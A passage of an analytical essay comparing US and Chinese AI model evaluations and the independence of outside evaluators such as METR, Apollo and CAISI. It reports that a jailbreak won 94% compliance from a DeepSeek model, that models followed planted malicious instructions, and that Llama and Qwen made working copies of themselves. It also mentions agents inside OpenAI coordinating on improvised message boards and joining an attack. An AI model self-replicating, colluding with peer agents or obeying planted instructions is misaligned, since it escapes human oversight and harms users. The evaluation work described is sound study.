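American suspicion about delay starts from the belief that one country will win the AI race. Trump has said that regulating AI could let China overtake the United States. Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes losing AI to China would leave America permanently subservient, though Sheehan adds that nuclear security specialists find this hard to believe. To anyone who shares Bessent's view, a Chinese proposal for restraint looks like an attempt to catch up.

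China has given this suspicion some support by often asking Washington to loosen chip controls as a condition for talking about AI, which makes safety look like something to trade. An adviser to the Chinese government now says Beijing may no longer feel the need to link the two, because Chinese laboratories have released so many impressive models since April. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks those laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can build on American work in alignment and security. If he is right, sharing American safety research could also help them compete.

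The suspicion about influence concerns international bodies. The White House complained in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. A year later, China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Beijing presents it as a response to poorer countries' needs, but an organization based in China could also spread Chinese standards.

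American officials have also alleged that China sends spies to unofficial dialogues where academics and retired officials discuss AI. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports the allegation without giving evidence. It could well be true, since attending a meeting is an easy way to gather information. Spying would give American participants good reason to guard what they say, but not to disbelieve what the Chinese participants say about AI risk. A participant who reports to the state may also be how the discussion reaches anyone in power.

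Official talks have a different problem. Seth Center, who led the American team in the 2024 dialogue, says that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" doesn't work for AI. In that dialogue, the Americans wanted technical detail while the Chinese side wanted a broader discussion. If Chinese negotiators may only repeat prepared lines, Americans learn little from them about what the Chinese government believes, even when the lines are true.

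Each government thinks the other would use a slowdown to improve its position, and both can be right because they have different slowdowns in mind. America would probably keep its lead if both countries slowed down while the chip controls remained, but China would probably catch up if America slowed down and the controls ended. The two governments can argue about those terms for years without addressing whether the models are dangerous.

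### A warning in the Party's own journal

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), roughly "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance". Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some Chinese readers interpret "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

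Those warnings take up two sentences of a long essay that is mostly about other subjects. Qing Yuan also covers faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and developing countries' lack of computing power. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and blames this rivalry for blocking cooperation on military AI, open models and risk assessment. The proposed remedies are mild. In an excerpt on *Qiushi*'s website, Qing Yuan recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and does not call for a slowdown.

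The essay could be a sign of real concern or a diplomatic gesture. It came out three days before President Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, when Beijing had reason to look responsible, and it suits China's claim to lead on AI governance. But the Party uses *Qiushi* to tell officials what to think, and those who read in it that AI might threaten human survival will find it harder to dismiss the idea as an American pretext. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning word for word on 27 November, after the meeting, so the journal did not print it only for the occasion. Because the same editors published it both times, the repetition is evidence only that they stand by it.

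Invented but plausible numbers show roughly how much the essay should count. Suppose an American official thinks it 30% likely that China's leaders are seriously worried about losing control of AI. If they are, there might be a 50% chance of such a passage appearing in *Qiushi* during the year. If they aren't, the chance might be 20%, because the passage has other uses. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, which raises the official's estimate to 52%, a substantial change that still leaves the question open.

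A restriction that held back Chinese companies would be better evidence of concern. The most obvious one would limit self-improvement, which Xue Lan wants humans to supervise. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea." If Beijing made those companies wait, it would be giving up something it wants, and Washington would find it much harder to dismiss the concern as insincere.

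### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, which also administers the chip controls. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses it, CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI is also the American industry's main point of contact for testing. Beijing would therefore be right to call it an interested source.

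| Chinese model (report) | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models | The best Chinese model so far, but behind leading US models on agent tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
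| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Probably the most capable open-weight model at release |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with the UK's AISI) | Leading US models, not named, and GLM-5.2 | Far behind the US models at hacking |

The first report was presented in the most political terms. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The largest gaps were in security. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's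 models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." The tests don't establish the second claim, because they covered one Chinese developer, and foreign AI also includes French and Canadian models. A reader can ignore Lutnick's statements and still learn from the 94% and 8% results if CAISI ran the tests fairly.

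CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking shows why it helps to publish the scores along with the summary. In its summary, CAISI emphasizes that Kimi K2 trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 on agent tasks, and the scores support this. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Kimi K2 scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5%. But the table also shows Kimi K2 beating Opus 4 on three of eight benchmarks and GPT-5 on one, a mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI called Kimi K2 "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, although it scored almost 14 points higher on CVE-Bench, another hacking test. On censorship, the model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so the finding matters much more to people who use it in Chinese.

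### The Kimi K3 test and its two readings

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later the American and British institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. They also used AISI's 32-step simulated company network, on which AISI had tested Mythos.

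| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The report gives most of these figures, and the American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 also failed to take full control of any target. Luck cannot explain the gap, because a model with no successes in 41 attempts could have a true success rate of at most about 9%, while the American models succeeded nearly half the time. However, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and it took over the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts. It can therefore attack small,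 poorly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in.

The size of the gap depends on which models Kimi K3 is compared with. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored Opus 4.8 at 38% and GPT-5.5 at 41% on ExploitBench, which would put Kimi K3 only a little behind two models then on public sale. This comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2's score went from 21% to 24% between the two reports. On the simulated network, Kimi K3's 17 steps are close to the 16 that AISI had recorded for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. It is fair to describe Kimi K3 both as "significantly below the most recent frontier" and as "level with a leading American model of five months ago".

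Lutnick used the first when he posted that the United States led because it was home to the greatest innovators the world had ever seen. Shen, in the Hong Kong-based South China Morning Post, concluded from the same numbers that Washington had less reason to worry about Chinese open models. An American official who wants tighter controls on Chinese AI might find that conclusion inconvenient, which is a small reason to trust the report.

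The institutes acknowledged several limits. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network again had no active defenders. They capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, and a model that works through problems at great length might have done better with more tokens. The British institute's participation guards against a purely American error, but Britain is a US ally, so the report is not joint evidence from parties with conflicting interests.

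### The Chinese objection, and the findings that don't fit it

Gao and Huang quote the nearest thing to a Chinese reply. Wang Shouyang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two colleagues say that running "security tests" on Chinese open models and then publishing "risk reports" is a typical way to scare companies off using them. Wang's team was describing think tanks, university researchers and cybersecurity firms, but the argument applies at least as well to a government institute.

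There is evidence for the strategy Wang's team described. In July Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote on X that the government didn't need to ban open models when agencies could "issue soft law that creates FUD", meaning fear, uncertainty and doubt. Axios reported that officials were considering a push to highlight security weaknesses in Chinese models, citing a source familiar with government discussions. Ball was out of office and Axios's source was anonymous, so neither the post nor the report proves what the administration decided, but a Chinese company would be unwise to ignore them.

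In the same month, CAISI also published findings favorable to a Chinese model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says that the model, from Zhipu (known internationally as Z.ai), was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and probably better at resisting hijacking than other open-weight models. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. The earlier DeepSeek report had found that an American model cost 35% less for similar performance, but CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. These findings go against CAISI's interest, which makes it harder to believe that it exists to frighten customers or that the department dictated the results.

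The same assessment also includes much that a Chinese developer would dislike. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build working attacks when the request looked like ordinary technical work. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI (2026) included both the favorable and unfavorable findings in its short summary, describing them as "mixed". Unlike the 2025 report on DeepSeek, the assessment includes no test of political bias.

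A more technical objection concerns how CAISI set up the models. It switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure ability and switched them on to measure safety, so no ordinary customer can get both the full ability and the safety that it measured. Each setup still suited its purpose, because the ability tests were meant to show the most a model can do and the safety tests what the public gets. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai applies to its online service, and acknowledged that tests of that service might give different results. Its findings therefore apply better to people who download the model than to Z.ai's own customers.

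### Eight months, or three?

The best-known number from these tests is CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI gives each model a single ability rating and assumes that the model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between that rating and the task's difficulty. Each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

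DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The scores in CAISI's report suggest how CAISI's result and DeepSeek's could both come from honest tests.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% |
| Science (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% |
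| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% |
| Software (PortBench, not public) | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 46% | 63% |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 on tests of science and mathematics but falls well behind on the bottom three tests, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. Two of those three use questions that developers are not supposed to have seen, so the model should not have learned the answers in training. This suggests a weakness that the public tests don't reveal. The hacking score is less certain because CAISI estimated it from a sample of the tasks.

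CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek could choose afterwards which ones to report, which is the selective publication described earlier. In a second case, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI found the model well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, but reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores on other tests, which suggests that Z.ai reports its results honestly.

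Other estimates of the gap are smaller, but they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all abilities tested | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking only | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking only | 6–7 months |
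| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general index | About 3 months |

CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 at hacking. The table's gaps for those comparisons are the times between the models' release dates. Epoch AI's figure comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated the last figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using scores published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

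Raschka's three-month figure does not refute CAISI's eight-month figure, because it describes a newer model, seven months later, on an index that gives different weights to different skills. If anything, the table counts against the idea that CAISI exaggerates the gap, because CAISI's hacking figure for GLM-5.2 is lower than Epoch AI's for open-weight models generally. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 465* (2026) that the UK institute also found that the hacking gap had shrunk during 2026. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on short tasks and simulated networks.

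It is also unclear which result an American agency would prefer. A large gap supports Lutnick's talk of dominance and the argument that America can slow down without falling behind, while a small gap supports tighter chip controls. A reader who suspects CAISI of bias but cannot tell in which direction should discount both kinds of result slightly.

### Which results can others repeat?

Outsiders can repeat much of CAISI's testing of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, used the settings its developer recommended and published the details. For the mathematics tests, it used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5–10% lower. Anyone with enough hardware can do the same and run ExploitBench, GPQA or SWE-Bench Verified. Outsiders could not repeat the Kimi K3 test when it came out because Moonshot had not yet released the weights, but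 they can now.

Outsiders can't repeat the tests whose questions CAISI keeps private. These include PortBench, which is part of the case for a large gap, and the private tests of hijacking and safeguards. CAISI has a good reason for secrecy, since developers could train their models on published questions. The score on ARC-AGI-2's private questions is easier to check, because a non-profit foundation holds the questions and could confirm it. For PortBench, CAISI could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions now and the questions themselves when it retires the test.

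The American half of each comparison is harder to check. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are closed models, and ordinary customers cannot switch off the outer safeguards as CAISI did. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access from China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore confirm that GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, but would have to trust CAISI's report that Mythos Preview scored 57%.

Other governments have begun to use the public weights. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test of GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at writing attack code.

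### Chinese tests

That result agrees with what the Chinese developer had said. When Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, it reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). CAISI had measured that predecessor at 21% to 24%, so American and Japanese agencies have both produced figures consistent with the company's claim. Zhipu's figure is also well below the 76% that the American and British institutes had found for the leading American models in July, so on this benchmark the company's own evidence supports Washington's view that a gap remained.

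Zhipu's publicity emphasised a different benchmark, CyberGym, on which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. The 0.7-point difference is too small to count as a lead, since the scores may come from different set-ups. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported the claim cautiously and noted that the model did worse than Western ones on other security and coding tests. SC Media had been just as careful with Anthropic's espionage report, so its caution does not look like prejudice against a Chinese source. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance", 2026) used the CyberGym score and Kimi K3's fourth place in a ranking of 189 models to show Chinese readers that the gap was narrowing. Zhou and Lutnick each chose accurate numbers that favoured their own country.

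Zhipu also said that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including Windows, Android and macOS. It had worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms. Those partners are less independent than they might seem to people in Washington, and perhaps in Beijing, but the claim doesn't depend on them because the people who maintain the software can check each flaw reported to them, as they have with the flaws Anthropic reported.

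Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for a time on safety grounds. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay. Readers should judge Zhipu's delay and Anthropic's restriction of Mythos by the same standard, whether they see such decisions as marketing or as signs of growing responsibility.

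Chinese researchers have also tested American and Chinese models side by side. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which applied a framework the lab had developed with Concordia AI. The lab examined seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication, and sorted models into green, yellow and red zones. None reached the red zone, though most were in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade people. Models from both countries fell into the same zones, so the results gave either government little basis for claiming that its country's models were safer.

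In an earlier and more alarming study, Fudan University researchers reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models, given suitable tools, could make separate working copies of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 90%. The Chinese model's higher score could be read as a warning about Alibaba or as a compliment to it, so the researchers' nationality doesn't help much in deciding how far to discount the result. Both models' weights are public, so a laboratory in either country can repeat the experiment instead of relying on the Fudan result.

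## Are independent evaluators believed, and how independent are they?

A reader who doubts OpenAI's account of its own model can turn to an independent evaluator, an outside organization that tests models or investigates incidents. The reader then discounts the evaluator's findings instead, by an amount that depends on the evaluator's ties to the developer.

An evaluator can depend on a developer for money, access to models, the choice of questions and permission to publish. Its staff may have friends or future employers at the company, or may see AI much as the company does. An evaluator may have some of these ties and not others. METR takes no money from AI companies. But when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published, as METR disclosed in its post about the test (METR, 2026).

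### Comparing the evaluators

The table applies these tests to METR, the government institutes in London and Washington, university researchers, and Apollo Research, a London group that studies whether models deceive their developers.

| | METR | Apollo Research | UK AISI | CAISI | Academic groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Donations, plus free use of developers' models | Began on charitable grants; also offers a monitoring product | British government | US Commerce Department | Universities and public grants, often with company money too |
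| Access | Deep at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | Narrow, at OpenAI | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary for closed models; downloads open ones | Public versions and open weights |
| Choice of questions | Its own, within an agreed scope | Its own, within an agreed scope | Its own, within government priorities | Partly set by the AI Action Plan | Their own |
| Control over publication | Developers can redact | OpenAI can redact | The government decides | The Commerce Department decides | Their own |
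| Staff ties | Friends at AI companies; a shared office | Joint research with OpenAI | Senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Main contact point for American industry | Students and colleagues who join companies |
| Outlook | Founded to study dangerous abilities | Founded to study deceptive models | Mixed | National security and competitiveness | Mixed |

METR refuses even donations from employees of frontier developers. But the companies give it a large supply of free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would cost it money. According to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, Britain's AI minister said that AISI would help direct the country's $675 million Sovereign AI fund. Helping to choose AI investments would give AISI some reason to want the industry to do well.

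University researchers have the most freedom to publish but usually the least access. They can also lose their accounts for probing a closed model in ways its terms of service forbid. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a safe harbour for outside evaluators, a legal protection that would cover tests made in good faith.

Limited access can undermine an otherwise independent test. METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol remotely and posted its results on 26 June. By then, agents inside OpenAI had been using improvised message boards for weeks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to place its own staff inside developers, but the dates support its argument.

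How evaluators' questions are chosen gets less attention than how evaluators are funded. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way "to confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety, which makes the company's own claims the starting point. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that developers' testing teams, made up mostly of adult technical professionals, look for the failures such people can imagine and so overlook what happens to children and the elderly. The outside evaluators in the table hire much the same kind of people.

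### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models at the time scored under 2%. Six weeks later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians had not known about its role.

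Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied in January 2025 that a contract had barred the group from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of o3's launch. He admitted that the group should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

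In April Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, partly on different problems, so Epoch's result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. The held-out set offered a better check. If a model solved 25% of the 250 problems whose answers OpenAI had and 5% of the 50 held-out problems, chance could hardly explain the gap, but it could if the model solved 15% of the held-out problems.

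Epoch AI let the company it was measuring control both the answers and the timing of the disclosure, and this mattered more than the quality of the problems. Readers who found out late had reason to wonder what else they hadn't been told. Epoch AI would have lost much less trust if it had disclosed the arrangement earlier.

### METR inside Anthropic

When Amodei promised in September 2026 to let evaluators into Anthropic, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators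 work. Another would have stopped evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, which would also have made it harder for evaluators to compare companies.

Anthropic announced its terms two days after the Reuters story. Six METR staff would get company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that the company could not veto their conclusions, but it could require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. The company gave its other evaluators less access and weaker rights to publish.

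METR published its first findings three weeks later. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of the same report. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate but more reassuring than the private one, and nobody outside Anthropic could have known that without METR.

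*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe which kinds of evidence were missing. The redactions may have had a narrow purpose, but they left readers relying on METR's word. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

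### Four assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that.

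| Assessor | What it gets | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions; findings from staff conversations need its confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
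| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; also publishes some findings |

(Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for success.)

Under these terms, OpenAI cannot suppress a whole report because it dislikes the conclusion. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that the company may not ask for a redaction "simply because a finding is unfavorable." But Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models, so OpenAI can block its results on such a model by not releasing the model. The July attack, which involved a more capable unreleased model, made these models the most urgent subject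 for evaluators to report on.

The pilot also limits what Apollo can publish from conversations. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers could then draw their own inference, much as buyers do when a seller stays silent. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the pilot.

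Critics thought the terms were too restrictive. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

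Even so, the pilot is far larger than the July investigation. It involves six Apollo staff for four months, or 24 person-months, while METR's three investigators spent 18 person-days on OpenAI's premises. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which access requests OpenAI declined. It will also give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is a useful second reader, but it isn't disinterested, because the Foundation owns a large share of OpenAI.

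Goodfire has the weakest claim to independence of the four. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Refusing that much money suggests that its founders value their independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with a potential buyer.

### Auditors and bank examiners

Companies listed on a stock exchange must have an outside auditor check their accounts, but they choose and pay the auditor themselves. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year amid accounting fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, put board members outside management in charge of hiring auditors, and created a body to inspect auditors.

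Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this kind of dependence in an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which must hire auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. For other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from taking away the factories' choice of auditor.

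METR and Transluce avoid the conflict of being paid by the developers they evaluate, but those developers still choose whether to work with them. Companies must have their accounts audited, so an auditor who loses a client knows that someone else will check the books, whereas a frontier developer could end METR's access without replacing it. Anthropic's choice of the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator also raises the concern about financial interest, because Accenture has a large business helping clients use Claude.

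Random assignment would be hard to copy while so few groups have the skills to evaluate models, but a public agency could at least approve a pool of evaluators and pay them from a levy. Illinois has taken a step in this direction with a law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

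Anthropic prefers to compare METR's staff to the examiners that American regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change its conduct. METR doesn't claim such powers, and describes its job as publishing evidence so that others can decide.

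Secrecy also hinders METR more than it hinders bank examiners. US law keeps most bank examination findings confidential, but examiners can act on them without persuading the public. METR can act only by persuading people, and each redaction makes that harder.

Legal authority doesn't prevent examiners from growing too close to the banks they supervise. Carmen Segarra, an examiner for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly recorded colleagues who supervised Goldman Sachs. In the recordings, which journalists published in 2014, some of them seemed reluctant to confront the bank. The New York Fed rejected her account. Six people who spend months in Anthropic's offices will face similar pressure.

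### Friends, funders and shared beliefs

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges praises the candour but argues that accountants with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated the people they were auditing, would have to withdraw from the audit.

METR and Anthropic have also had some of the same backers. METR lists among its supporters the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Tallinn and Eric Schmidt both funded Anthropic in 2021. METR also lists the UK's AISI as a supporter, so two of the best-known independent evaluators are financially linked. Staff move between groups too. Ryan Greenblatt, who publicly questioned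 OpenAI in July while at Redwood Research, now appears on METR's staff list.

Critics draw opposite conclusions from these ties. Readers should discount METR's reassurances if it is too close to Anthropic, but its warnings if it belongs to a movement that expects catastrophe. In either case, agreement between METR, Apollo and Redwood is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators, because a shared motive could bias all three in the same direction. Apollo's monitoring product also gives it a commercial interest in warnings.

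In reply, METR cites its rules, under which it tries to remove conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any that remain in the reports they affect. Its record is a better defence, because it has disappointed both sets of critics. In 2025 it ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random half. The programmers expected the tools to make them 24% faster, but tasks took them 19% longer. Sceptics of AI quoted the result widely. An organisation that wanted only to raise alarm about AI's abilities would probably not have published it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

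A shared outlook is a better reason to doubt METR's interpretations, such as its account of agents helping their "peers", than to doubt its count of the agents that joined the July attack.

### Has an outside finding changed anyone's mind?

Developers have made changes in response to evaluators, at least in their written reports. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of sabotaging people's work. Anthropic showed METR unredacted drafts and answered follow-up questions. Both the company's report and METR's review went through several revisions, so readers of the final texts could not easily tell which organization had persuaded the other.

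A second, clearer case came in spring 2026, when METR found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match (METR, 2026). METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices five months later, which is good evidence that an evaluator can publicly disagree with a developer and keep its access.

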